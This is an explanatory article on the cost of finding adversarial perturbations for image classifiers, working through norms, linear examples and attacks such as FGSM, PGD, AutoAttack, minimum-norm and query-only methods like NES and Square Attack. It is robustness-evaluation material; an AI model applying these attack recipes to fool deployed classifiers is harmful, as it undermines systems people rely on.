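# The cost of finding adversarial perturbations and how input priors change it

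## What an adversarial perturbation is and what it costs

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a machine-learning model give a wrong output. In the usual example, someone adds a faint pattern to a photograph that an image classifier labels correctly. The classifier then reports a different object, although the picture looks the same to a person. Engineers search for these perturbations to judge how far they can trust a model.

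An adversarial perturbation has two costs. One is its size, the length of the change to the input, and the other is its search cost, the computation an attacker uses to find it. Search cost is counted in queries, where one query is one pass through the model. The two costs are easy to confuse, and an evaluator who gives up after a long search may call a model robust even though a tiny perturbation exists. Both costs depend on assumptions about the input, called input priors. For images, the main prior is smoothness, which means that neighbouring pixels tend to change together and that a reasonable model's output should change slowly as its input changes.

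The problem is older than deep learning. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace it to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon after Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen edits could get a spam email past a linear filter and leave the message readable. In 2013 two groups used gradients to find the same weakness in non-linear models. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017; first published 2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, got malicious PDF files past small neural networks and support vector machines (classifiers that separate two classes by the widest possible gap). Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, fooled deep image networks with changes too faint to notice, and named the altered images adversarial examples. They presented the result as the failure of a smoothness prior. A tiny change to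 a picture does not normally change what it shows, and people had assumed that an accurate network's predictions would be similarly stable near its training images.

### The classifier, its gradient and who can see it

A classifier takes an input x, here a list of d pixel values between 0 and 1, and returns one number, called a logit, for each class. The predicted class is the one with the largest logit. A loss function measures how badly the output fits the correct label, and training uses the derivatives of the loss with respect to the model's weights to adjust them and reduce the loss. An attacker can instead compute the derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. These d derivatives form the input gradient, and each one measures how fast the loss rises as its pixel brightens. Computing all of them takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.

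A white-box attack can use the model's gradients, while a black-box attack can use only its outputs. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) divides black-box attacks into score-based ones, which use numerical scores, and decision-based ones, which use only the final label. Biggio and Roli describe a gray-box case, where the attacker knows the type of model but not its trained weights and builds a surrogate from similar data.

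They also argue that a black-box attacker has some knowledge. Anyone who attacks an image network knows that its inputs are pixels and has a fair idea of what kind of pictures it was trained on, which is enough to form an input prior.

### Measuring size

The size of a perturbation δ depends on the norm, the rule that turns a list of changes into a single length. Four are in common use:

- ℓ0 counts how many values change at all (strictly speaking it is not a norm).
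- ℓ1 adds up the absolute changes.
- ℓ2 is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any one value.

A scratch across a photograph is small in ℓ0 but may be large in ℓ∞, while a faint haze over the whole picture is large in ℓ0 and small in ℓ∞.

Evaluators usually pick one norm and one perturbation budget ε, the largest perturbation size an attack may use. They then report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs the model still classifies correctly after the attack. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) argue for reporting the whole robustness curve, which plots robust accuracy against ε, because the curves of two models can cross. When they moved the ℓ2 budget away from its usual value on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, 17 defences shifted by at least five places in the ranking.

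### The linear case, worked through

The smallest adversarial perturbation can be calculated exactly for a linear model. The model's score is s(x) = w·x + b, where w·x is the sum of each pixel multiplied by its weight, and a positive score means the correct class. The margin, m, is the score at the original input. With several classes, s is the gap between the correct class's logit and a rival's, and the attacker picks the rival that requires the smallest perturbation. Adding a perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, so the input reaches the decision boundary when w·δ = −m.

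Take ℓ∞ first. No pixel may move by more than ε, so the best use of the allowance is to move every pixel by the full ε against the sign of its weight. Each pixel then lowers the score by ε|wᵢ|, and together they lower it by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Setting this equal to m gives

smallest ℓ∞ perturbation = m/‖w‖₁.

In ℓ2, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that w·δ can never exceed ‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂ in magnitude, and that it gets there only when δ is parallel to w. The perturbation must therefore have length at least m/‖w‖₂, and δ = −m·w/‖w‖₂² has exactly that length:

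smallest ℓ2 perturbation = m/‖w‖₂.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) derives both from Hölder's inequality, which pairs each norm on the perturbation with a partner norm on the weights. The partner of ℓ1 is ℓ∞, so under ℓ1 the smallest successful perturbation changes only the feature with the largest weight. Biggio and colleagues observed this pattern when they attacked a linear model whose features were counts of keywords in PDF files, which an attacker can raise but not easily lower. The attack kept adding the highest-weighted keyword until it reached a cap, then moved to the next. Five to ten additions were enough for almost every file.

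Now put in numbers. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values. Let every weight have magnitude 0.02, with whatever signs, and let m = 1. Then ‖w‖₂ = 0.02 × √3,072 ≈ 1.11, and the smallest ℓ2 perturbation is about 0.90. The sum ‖w‖₁ is 61.44, so the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation is about 0.016, a little over 4/255, or four brightness steps in an ordinary 8-bit image. Because the weights all have the same magnitude, one and the same perturbation achieves both minima. (The formulas ignore the limits of the pixel range; a pixel that is already black cannot get darker.)

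*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses this arithmetic to explain why adversarial examples exist. The effect on the score grows with the number of inputs while the ℓ∞ size stays fixed, so thousands of invisible changes add up to a large change in the score, and even a linear model can be vulnerable. Goodfellow et al. tested a logistic regression, which is linear, that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. Moving every pixel by 0.25 against the sign of its weight raised the error to 99%. A change of a quarter of the pixel range is visible, but the digits were close to pure black and white and people could still read them.

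For a deep network, the input gradient takes the place of w, but only near the current input, so attacks on networks usually take many steps.

### Why finding it takes a search

An attacker who adds random noise instead of following the gradient needs a perturbation about 55 times longer, because a random direction is nearly orthogonal to w. In the example, a random perturbation of unit length typically changes the score by ‖w‖₂/√3,072, or 0.02, so the noise needs an ℓ2 length near 50 to move the score by 1. Spread evenly over the image, that is a change of about 0.9 in every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, which would destroy the picture.

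*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves that this factor of √d carries over to non-linear classifiers as long as the decision boundary does not curve too sharply. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) derives the same scaling under both kinds of noise for linear classifiers with random weights. Szegedy and colleagues had already seen the gap on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to 0%, while Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 reduced it only to 51%, even though the digits were hardly readable. The noise was about 16 times larger than the adversarial changes, which is the same order of magnitude as √784 = 28.

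Fawzi and colleagues also studied the case between a random direction and a full search, in which the attacker looks for the smallest perturbation within a random subspace. If the subspace has k of the input's d dimensions, that perturbation is about √(d/k) times the size of the true minimum. With 1% of the dimensions, the factor is only 10. They checked the formula on four image networks, using subspaces with between 1% and 25% of the dimensions, and the average measured size was within 10% of the prediction. This matters for priors because an attacker can discard most of the search space and still find a fairly small perturbation.

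### How the two costs come apart

In the linear example, a white-box attacker gets w from one forward and one backward pass, which count as two queries. A score-based attacker can also recover w by changing each pixel slightly in turn and observing the score, which takes 3,073 queries. Both attackers find the same perturbation, of size 0.90, but the one without access to the gradient needs about 1,500 times as many queries.

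Attacks on real networks trade perturbation size against computing time. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran three attacks on the same CIFAR-10 network and recorded each attack's computing time and the average ratio of the perturbation's ℓ2 norm to the image's.

| Attack | Average size | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step (Goodfellow and colleagues) | 12% | 0.18 s |
| DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues) | 2.3% | 1.1 s |
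| Penalised optimisation (Szegedy and colleagues) | 2.4% | over 50 s |

Using six times the computation reduced the perturbation's size by a factor of five, but another fifty-fold increase brought no further reduction. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the one-step attack, which targets the ℓ∞ norm rather than ℓ2 and used a single ε for all images, large enough to change the predicted class of 90% of them.

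In the PDF experiment by Biggio and colleagues, neural networks at first looked much harder to evade than support vector machines. The networks' score was almost flat away from the boundary, so the gradient was close to zero and the attack stalled after a few steps or made no progress at all. Biggio and colleagues then added a prior to the attack, a term that pulled each malicious file towards regions where legitimate files are common. Evasion became far more likely, with the same models and the same limit on changes. The small perturbations had existed from the start, but the gradient had not led the attack to them, a condition now known as gradient masking.

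The same prior term made the attack on the linear support vector machine worse. The gradient already pointed along the shortest route, and the prior moved the attack off that route, so evasion often took more changes.

### Upper and lower bounds

Nobody has a formula for the size of the smallest perturbation that changes a deep network's output, so evaluators bound it from above and below. A successful attack gives an upper bound. If it finds a perturbation of size 0.5 that flips the label, the smallest one is at most 0.5. A certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation below a stated size changes the output, gives a lower bound. A failed attack gives neither, because there may be no such perturbation within the budget or the search may have missed it. Scionis and colleagues point out that evaluators cannot tell from a high robust accuracy alone whether the defence is strong or the attack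 is weak.

For the linear score, the Cauchy–Schwarz certificate and the attack along −w give the same bound, 0.90. For deep networks the two bounds can be far apart. Szegedy and colleagues bounded how much each layer of AlexNet, an early deep image network, could stretch a change in its input. Their eight bounds multiply to roughly 790,000, so even a logit margin of 10 would be guaranteed safe only against ℓ2 changes of about 0.00001, which is too small to be useful. They noted that a large bound does not show that adversarial examples exist, whereas a small one guarantees that they do not.

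### Where a prior can enter

A prior can be used in the attack, in the model's training, or in processing the input before classification. The linear example is enough to show the effect of each.

Suppose an attacker assumes that neighbouring pixels change together, and tries only perturbations that are constant over 2 × 2 blocks in each colour channel. That leaves 768 free values, so a score-based attacker needs 769 queries rather than 3,073. The smallest perturbation that flips the label can't be smaller than before, because these smooth perturbations are a subset of the original ones. How much larger it gets depends on the weights. If their signs agree within each block, it stays at 0.90. If the signs are random, it roughly doubles to 1.8, as the √(d/k) rule predicts. If the weights cancel in every block, no smooth perturbation flips the label, and the failed search doesn't tell the attacker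 whether a non-smooth one would.

A prior in training acts on w. Szegedy and colleagues suggested penalizing each layer's stretching bound, which would push the model towards outputs that change slowly with the input. But smaller weights alone don't guarantee a larger m/‖w‖₂, because halving both w and b also halves the margin m and leaves the ratio unchanged. To increase the ratio, the penalty has to shrink ‖w‖₂ by a larger factor than m.

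One way to process the input is to blur the image before passing it to the model. If the blur is a linear operation A, the score becomes w·(Ax) + b, and the effective weights are Aᵀw, a smoothed version of w in which pixel-to-pixel alternations largely cancel. The size of the smallest perturbation is the new margin divided by the norm of Aᵀw, so it grows if the norm shrinks by a larger factor than the margin does. An attacker with white-box access to both the blur and the model can compute the gradient through both, so this minimum size is the cost to measure. An attack that ignores the blur will overstate it.

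## Measuring the cost with the model's gradients

An evaluator who can compute the input gradient can use two kinds of attack. A fixed-budget attack searches for any error within a perturbation budget ε, while a minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. The first gives only an upper bound on the model's robust accuracy, and the second gives only an upper bound on the size of the smallest such perturbation. So when two attacks on the same model disagree, the one that finds more errors or smaller perturbations is closer to the true value.

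### One gradient step

The simplest fixed-budget attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues derived from the linear case. It moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here ∇ₓL is the input gradient of the loss L, and "sign" turns each derivative into +1, −1 or 0. The attacker then clips any pixel that has left the valid range. Computing the gradient takes two queries, and checking whether the label has changed takes a third. With ε = 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues got a deep network to misclassify 89.4% of the test images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits.

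How well the FGSM step works on a deep network depends on how close to linear the loss stays across the whole budget. Many networks are made of linear pieces joined together, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they are markedly less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. A larger step doesn't always help. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites tests on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, in which FGSM produced an error rate of 63–69% whether ε was 2 or 32 brightness steps out of 255.

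### Many steps, with a projection

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test. The ℓ∞ update is

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ)))

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns the nearest point that lies within the budget and the valid pixel range. In ℓ∞ this means clipping each pixel separately. In ℓ2 it means shrinking the whole perturbation to length ε if it has grown longer. (Despite its name, the attack climbs the loss.)

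Take an image with two pixels, both at 0.5, and a made-up model whose margin is

s = 0.38 − 4a + b − 20ab

where a and b are the changes to the two pixels. The label flips when s drops below zero. Let the loss be −s, so that its gradient is (4 + 20b, −1 + 20a), and set ε = 0.1 and α = 0.06.

At the original image the gradient is (4, −1), so the first step brightens pixel 1 by 0.06 and darkens pixel 2 by 0.06. Both changes are within the budget. At the new point the gradient is (2.8, 0.2), so the sign for pixel 2 has reversed. The second step brightens both pixels by 0.06, which brings the total changes to (0.12, 0). The change to pixel 1 now exceeds the budget, so the projection reduces it to 0.10.

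| Point | Change to pixel 1 | Change to pixel 2 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0 | 0 | 0.38 |
| After step 1 | +0.06 | −0.06 | 0.152 |
| Step 2 before projection | +0.12 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Step 2 after projection | +0.10 | 0 | −0.02 |
| FGSM, for comparison | +0.10 | −0.10 | 0.08 |

PGD flips the label and FGSM doesn't, because FGSM fixes its direction from the first gradient, which darkens pixel 2. Raising ε wouldn't help, since the margin never drops below 0.0675 along that direction, although a perturbation of size 0.082 that brightens both pixels is enough to flip the label. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) similarly notes that tuning ε after a successful FGSM attack may still not give the smallest perturbation, because the search covers only one direction.

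### Step count and restarts

PGD can stop at a local maximum of the loss, so Mądry and colleagues start it from a random point within the budget and repeat it from others. They tested this on an MNIST model that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on attacked images. At ε = 0.3, FGSM left the model's accuracy at 95.6%. One PGD run of 40 steps lowered it to 93.2%, one of 100 steps to 91.8%, and twenty restarts of 100 steps to 89.3%. That last attack takes about 4,000 queries per image, fifty times the 80 needed for the single 40-step run, and lowers accuracy by another 3.9 points. On their CIFAR-10 model, at ε = 8/255, accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

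They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of a handful of images. In further tests, the perturbations PGD found were far apart and nearly perpendicular to each other, but their losses were almost the same. They conjectured from this that no other attack using only gradients of the loss would find a perturbation with a much higher loss, and that a model robust to PGD would be robust to all such attacks.

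The conjecture has held up fairly well for the models they trained. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, later lowered the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 44.0% and the MNIST model's to 88.5%, only slightly below the original figures. The conjecture has been much less reliable for other people's models, mainly because of two easily overlooked settings, the loss and the step size.

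### The loss and the step size

The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. Its input gradient shrinks in proportion to 1 − p. If there are two classes and the correct logit leads by 10, 1 − p is about 0.00005. A gradient this small is harmless because PGD uses only the sign of each derivative. Multiplying every logit by 20 leaves the predicted labels unchanged but reduces 1 − p to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The computed gradient is then zero, and so is its sign, so PGD doesn't change the input.

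Carlini and Wagner, whose own attack comes up below, had used the difference between the largest wrong logit and the correct one as a loss. It is positive exactly when the model is wrong, and it doesn't fade as the model grows confident. It does still change with the scale of the logits, so Croce and Hein divided it by another difference to get the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − largest other logit) / (z₁ − z₃)

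where z_y is the correct logit and z₁ and z₃ are the largest and third-largest logits. For logits of 5, 3 and 1, with the first class correct, DLR is −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying all three by 100 leaves it at −0.5.

Croce and Hein also replaced PGD's fixed step size with an automatic schedule, so the user sets only the number of steps. Their method, Auto-PGD (APGD), starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole allowed region, and adds momentum, so that each move keeps part of the previous one. In a run of 100 steps, it checks progress after steps 22, 41 and 57, and then at shorter intervals. It halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, it restarts from the best point so far.

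On 43 models built to resist ℓ∞ attacks, the best fixed-step version of PGD with cross-entropy left an average robust accuracy of 54.8%. APGD's automatic schedule lowered that to 54.0%, and switching its loss to DLR lowered it to 48.5%, so the choice of loss mattered more than the schedule on these models. Differences on individual models can be much larger than these averages suggest. One CIFAR-10 model kept 89.5% accuracy against APGD with cross-entropy but 0% against a targeted version with DLR.

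A targeted attack pushes the input towards one chosen wrong class. An evaluator who wants any error can run it against several classes and keep whatever works. Croce and Hein found the targeted attack stronger than the untargeted DLR attack on 35 of 36 models outside MNIST, by as much as 12 points. They ran the targeted attack nine times and the untargeted one five times, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

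### AutoAttack

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in the same paper, combines four attacks with fixed settings. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

- APGD with cross-entropy makes one untargeted run of 100 steps. It is the cheapest part, and the strongest on models that add randomness to their output.
- APGD with a targeted form of DLR makes nine runs of 100 steps, one for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. It was most often the best single attack on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and never fell more than 12 points short of the best.
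- Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) also makes nine targeted runs, but is a minimum-norm attack. At each step it approximates the boundary between the correct class and the target as flat, and moves towards it.
- Square Attack spends 5,000 queries on random changes and uses no gradients at all, so it can succeed where the other three follow a useless gradient. It was the strongest part on MNIST.

Of the four attacks, only the targeted APGD never failed badly. In their worst cases, FAB fell short by 59 percentage points, Square Attack by 70 and APGD with cross-entropy by 89. On one CIFAR-10 model, FAB found no errors, Square Attack cut accuracy from 79.3% to 20.4%, and all four attacks together cut it to 18.5%.

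Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from recent papers. For all but one model, it found a lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported, and for 13 the drop exceeded 10 percentage points. They proposed it as a minimum test for new defences, not a definitive one. It has remained in use, and the robustness tests in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) ran it at several values of ε.

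The attack takes more queries on robust models, because each later part runs only on the images that survived the earlier ones. An image that fails at the first part takes about 200 queries, while one that survives all four takes at least 8,800.

### Searching for the smallest perturbation

DeepFool, the minimum-norm attack by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, applies the linear formula repeatedly until the label flips. At each step, it treats the model as linear around the current point, computes the shortest move to the boundary and makes that move.

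On the two-pixel model, the margin is 0.38 and the absolute values of its gradient sum to 5, so DeepFool's first ℓ∞ move has size 0.38/5 = 0.076. This would reach the boundary exactly on a linear model. Here the margin is still 0.116, and a second move of 0.039 brings the changes to about (0.115, −0.037), where the label flips. The true minimum is 0.082. DeepFool overshoots it by 40% because it stops at the first perturbation that causes an error and does not search for a smaller one. If the evaluator had compared 0.115 with a budget of 0.1, the model would have seemed robust, even though PGD broke it in two steps.

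Carlini and Wagner's attack puts the size and the error into one objective. In ℓ2 it minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(margin, 0)

where the second term disappears as soon as the label flips, and the weight c sets how much the error matters relative to the size. The linear example with 3,072 pixel values illustrates the effect of c. With a margin of 1 and ‖w‖₂ = 1.11, the best solution for c = 1 is a perturbation of length 0.55, too short to flip the label. Once c reaches about 1.63, the solution is 0.90, the true minimum. On a deep network nobody knows the right c in advance. If it is too small the attack fails, and if it is far too large the optimiser mostly ignores the size. The attack therefore searches over c and repeats the whole optimisation for each value. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, report that most implementations default to 10,000 steps in each of several such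 runs.

The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN), from *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021), avoids that search by adjusting ε as it runs. It starts with no perturbation and an infinite ε, so its first moves are unconstrained. *HO-FMN* (2024), which tunes the attack's settings automatically, describes FMN as alternating between two steps. The first is a PGD move within the current ε. The second reduces ε to just below the smallest successful perturbation when the input is misclassified, and lets it grow again if the input stops being misclassified. The changes to ε shrink over the run, as does the step size, which follows a cosine curve in the standard version, according to *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization* (2023). In the original tests, FMN found smaller perturbations than competing attacks in ℓ0 and ℓ1, and comparable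 ones in ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

The ℓ0 norm needs a separate method because it counts changed pixels and so has no useful gradient. The σ-zero attack replaces the count with a smooth approximation, in which a pixel contributes almost 0 if its change is tiny and almost 1 if its change is large. The attack follows the gradient of this approximation and resets the smallest changes to zero as it goes.

### Choosing between the two kinds

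A fixed-budget attack suits an evaluator who has a reason to use a particular ε, such as a standard the model has to meet. The attack can stop at the first error or use the rest of its budget to make the model more confident in that error. A minimum-norm attack leaves its result close to the decision boundary, where a slight random shift in the model's output can undo the error. Croce and Hein therefore left FAB, a minimum-norm attack, out of their tests on randomised models.

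One run of a minimum-norm attack gives the whole robustness curve, while a fixed-budget attack gives one point per run. Robust accuracy at any ε is the share of images for which the size of the smallest perturbation found is larger than ε. This size is zero for images that the model already gets wrong.

Repeating a fixed-budget attack with different values of ε turns it into a minimum-norm attack. Cinà and colleagues did this with APGD and found that it performed as well as purpose-built minimum-norm attacks in most norms, so the choice between the two types depends more on what the evaluator wants to report than on attack strength.

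### How close an attack comes to the best known

Cinà and colleagues designed AttackBench to compare attacks fairly. They ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on CIFAR-10 and the best of them on ImageNet, with a limit of 2,000 queries per image. For each image, they recorded the smallest perturbation found by any attack. The robustness curve built from these perturbations is the attack frontier.

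Their score, which Scionis and colleagues call the Attack Optimality Index (AOI), measures how close an attack's curve comes to the frontier:

AOI = (ρ₀ε_min − A) / (ρ₀ε_min − A*)

where ρ₀ is the accuracy without any attack, ε_min is the budget at which the frontier reaches zero accuracy, and A and A* are the areas under the attack's curve and the frontier up to that budget. An attack that matches the frontier everywhere scores 1, and one that finds nothing within ε_min scores 0.

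Suppose a model classifies three images correctly, and the smallest known perturbations are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. An attack finds perturbations of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6. Its area is 0.433 and the frontier's is 0.4, so its AOI is (0.6 − 0.433)/(0.6 − 0.4) = 0.83. If the third image had needed 1.8 rather than 0.6, the same error on the first image would have given an AOI of 0.97. A few very robust images can push every attack's score towards 1, so a gap of one percentage point may matter more than it seems.

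These are some of the ℓ2 results on CIFAR-10, averaged over five models:

| Attack | Queries per image | AOI |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step, with a search over ε | 61 | 37.9% |
| DeepFool | 511 | 40.6% |
| FMN | 1,996 | 90.8% |
| APGD, with a search over ε | 1,530 | 92.9% |
| Decoupled direction and norm (DDN) | 1,996 | 92.9% |

Like FMN, DDN is a minimum-norm attack that adjusts the perturbation's length separately from its direction. In ℓ0, σ-zero scored 98.4% and FMN scored 85.3%. No attack reached 100%, so on some images even the best one missed a smaller perturbation that another had found. The top-ranked attacks all changed their step size during the run, and nearly all used only the gradient's direction or sign.

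Scores could differ more between implementations of one attack than between different attacks. In ℓ1, the original APGD code scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 and the version in one popular library about 26%. The library ran five restarts by default instead of one, which used up the queries before the attack had tried smaller budgets. Restarts helped Mądry and colleagues, who had plenty of queries, but under a tight limit they can take computation away from a more useful search. On ImageNet in ℓ2, the original code did worse, scoring 36.2% with the cross-entropy loss, while a version in another library scored 95.9% with the DLR loss.

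The query limit also affects how to interpret the low scores. Carlini and Wagner's attack scored among the worst in ℓ∞, at 62.5%, but Cinà and colleagues had to fit its whole search over c into 2,000 queries. The result shows that the attack is a poor choice when computation is scarce, but doesn't show what it would find if run for its usual length.

### Ensembles built to a query budget

In *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026), Scionis and colleagues used the AOI to choose which attacks to combine and how many queries to give each. They chose from seven minimum-norm attacks, including FMN, σ-zero and a new minimum-norm version of APGD, with restarts and targeted runs as options. Their algorithm started with an empty ensemble and repeatedly gave more queries to whichever attack raised the average AOI most per query. This produced ensembles for budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per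 image, and each larger ensemble contained the smaller ones.

They chose the ensembles on 17 defended models and tested them on 13 others, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet, with 1,000 images each. The table gives the number of those 13 models on which the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack.

| Norm | AOI, 4,000 queries | AOI, 12,000 queries | Robust accuracy at the usual ε, 12,000 queries |
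|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 8 | 13 | 10 |
| ℓ2 | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 9 | 10 | 5 |

The strongest result is in ℓ2, where the 12,000-query ensemble lowered robust accuracy at the usual ε by 1.5 points more than AutoAttack on average. In ℓ∞, where most earlier work has concentrated, AutoAttack stayed ahead by 0.2 points on average. A comparison at one ε favors AutoAttack, because it is designed for a single ε while the ensembles are designed for a whole range of ε.

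The AOI columns are biased in the opposite direction. AutoAttack does not return a smallest perturbation, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and connected the points with straight lines. Where the true curve dips below one of these lines, AutoAttack looks slightly weaker than it is. The savings in computation also vary between models. At the usual ℓ2 budget, AutoAttack used between 5,800 and 7,100 queries per image on seven of the 13 models, but fewer than 4,000 on the other six, where most images were misclassified early.

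A more basic limit is that the frontier depends on which attacks are in the pool. An AOI of 99% means that an ensemble found nearly everything the pool's attacks could find, and the score doesn't change if they all miss the same small perturbation. The pool contains only gradient-based attacks, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that it can't fairly evaluate models whose gradients are misleading or don't exist.

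Their case for reporting whole curves depends less on the details of the pool. In addition to the ranking changes on CIFAR-10 in ℓ2, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places in ℓ∞ as ε varied. Some movement is inevitable because rankings at very small budgets mostly reflect ordinary accuracy. But they also found pairs of models whose curves cross beyond the usual ε, so the model that does better on the standard test is weaker against slightly larger perturbations. Rankings also depend on the norm. The CIFAR-10 model that ranked first in ℓ∞ was in the bottom half in the other three norms.

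The nested ensembles can also save queries. More queries can only lower a model's measured curve, so if a new model's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established model's curve after 12,000, Scionis and colleagues recommend rejecting the new model without further tests. This is a sensible screening rule, but it compares the new model with the old one's measured robustness, which is only an upper bound. A stronger attack could still lower the old model's curve and reverse the order.

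### Reading robustness from the attack's path

All of these measures use only the endpoint of an attack, but PGD also produces a path to it. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, tested whether a smooth, slow rise in the loss along this path is a sign of a robust model. He trained one small network normally and two with adversarial training, at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing. He then recorded 20-step PGD attacks on 3,000 images per model.

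The loss rose along almost the same curve for the two adversarially trained models, with average final values of 0.388 and 0.440. But when Durgule attacked both at ε = 0.2, one kept 68.2% accuracy and the other 8.4%. He concludes that the loss curve is a poor guide to robustness and the number of steps before the first error distinguishes the models better.

The evidence for this is weaker than the contrast suggests. Durgule recorded the paths he compares at ε = 0.1, where the two models have similar robust accuracies (73.0% and 75.3%), so one would expect similar loss curves. The 60-point gap occurs at a different budget. The advantage of counting steps is also partly built in, because the images that survive all 20 steps are the ones counted in robust accuracy, apart from the effect of restarts.

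His result on gradient direction is more useful. Near the start of the attack, successive gradients had an average cosine similarity of 0.76 (1 means identical directions) in the model trained at ε = 0.1 and 0.20 in the model trained at ε = 0.2. The model with the steadier gradients was no more robust at ε = 0.1 and far less robust at ε = 0.2. With one small network and one dataset, this can't establish a general rule, but it is a counterexample to the idea that steady gradients indicate a robust model.

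## Measuring the cost from the model's outputs alone

Evaluators can search for adversarial perturbations with forward passes alone. This is useful when they can't compute the input gradient, either because they can only submit inputs and read outputs or because part of the model isn't differentiable. It is also useful when they can compute the gradient but suspect that it is misleading.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

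A model that returns a score for each class lets the attacker compute the loss at any input, and the losses at two nearby inputs give a slope. The finite-difference method measures the slope of the loss L in a direction v as

(L(x + hv) − L(x)) / h

where h is a small step. A smaller h gives a more accurate slope until rounding errors take over. Changing each input value in turn, as in the linear example, gives the whole gradient. Each query yields one of its d numbers, so this takes d queries, plus one for the unchanged image. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, give the figure for Inception v3, an ImageNet network whose input has 268,203 values. One gradient costs 268,204 queries. PGD needs a new gradient at every step, so ten steps would cost about 2.7 million, compared with 20 for an attacker who can run the backward pass.

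An attack can succeed with much less than the full gradient. Ilyas and colleagues took a single FGSM step on 1,000 ImageNet images with ε = 0.05, using the correct gradient sign for a random 20% of the values and random signs for the rest. The step still made the model misclassify more than 60% of the images.

The linear model explains why. Half of the random signs are correct by chance, so 60% of all the signs help the attacker and 40% hurt, which leaves about a fifth of the full effect. A step of 0.05 with these signs lowers a linear score about as much as a step of 0.01 with every sign correct, or 2.5 brightness levels out of 255. In the FGSM tests cited earlier, a step of about that size with every sign correct caused errors at a similar rate. The attacker would need a better estimate against a model that resists such steps.

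*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) uses natural evolution strategies (NES) to get a rough estimate of the gradient from far fewer queries. The attacker draws k random directions with Gaussian entries, measures the slope along each, and averages the directions, weighting each by its slope. The attacker then takes a PGD step along this average and repeats.

The √(d/k) rule for random subspaces also applies here on a linear model if k is much smaller than d. With 2,000 queries on Inception v3, an ℓ2 perturbation in the estimated direction has to be about 12 times as long as the minimum. Dividing the 2,000 queries among 20 steps gives roughly the same result because the random errors of the separate steps partly cancel.

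Ilyas and colleagues allowed NES up to 10,000 queries per image. It succeeded on 77.8% of images in ℓ∞, using 1,735 queries on average, and on 65.6% in ℓ2, using 2,938. These averages leave out the failures, and counting each failure as 10,000 queries raises the ℓ∞ average to about 3,600. NES's estimate is close to the best possible for an attacker who assumes nothing about the gradient, so using far fewer queries requires either a prior or a search that doesn't estimate the gradient.

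### Random search

Square Attack, one of the four parts of AutoAttack, makes random changes and keeps those that help. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, describe an ℓ∞ version with these steps:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, moving each colour channel of each stripe up or down by ε at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position and a random sign for each colour channel, and set every value in the square to that sign's extreme, +ε or −ε from the original.
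3. Query the model. Keep the change if the margin between the correct class and its closest rival has fallen, and undo it otherwise.
4. Repeat with squares that shrink on a fixed schedule, until the label flips or the queries run out.

On a 224 × 224 image with a limit of 10,000 queries, the squares shrink from 50 pixels wide to 3. The attack needs the scores only to tell whether the margin has fallen.

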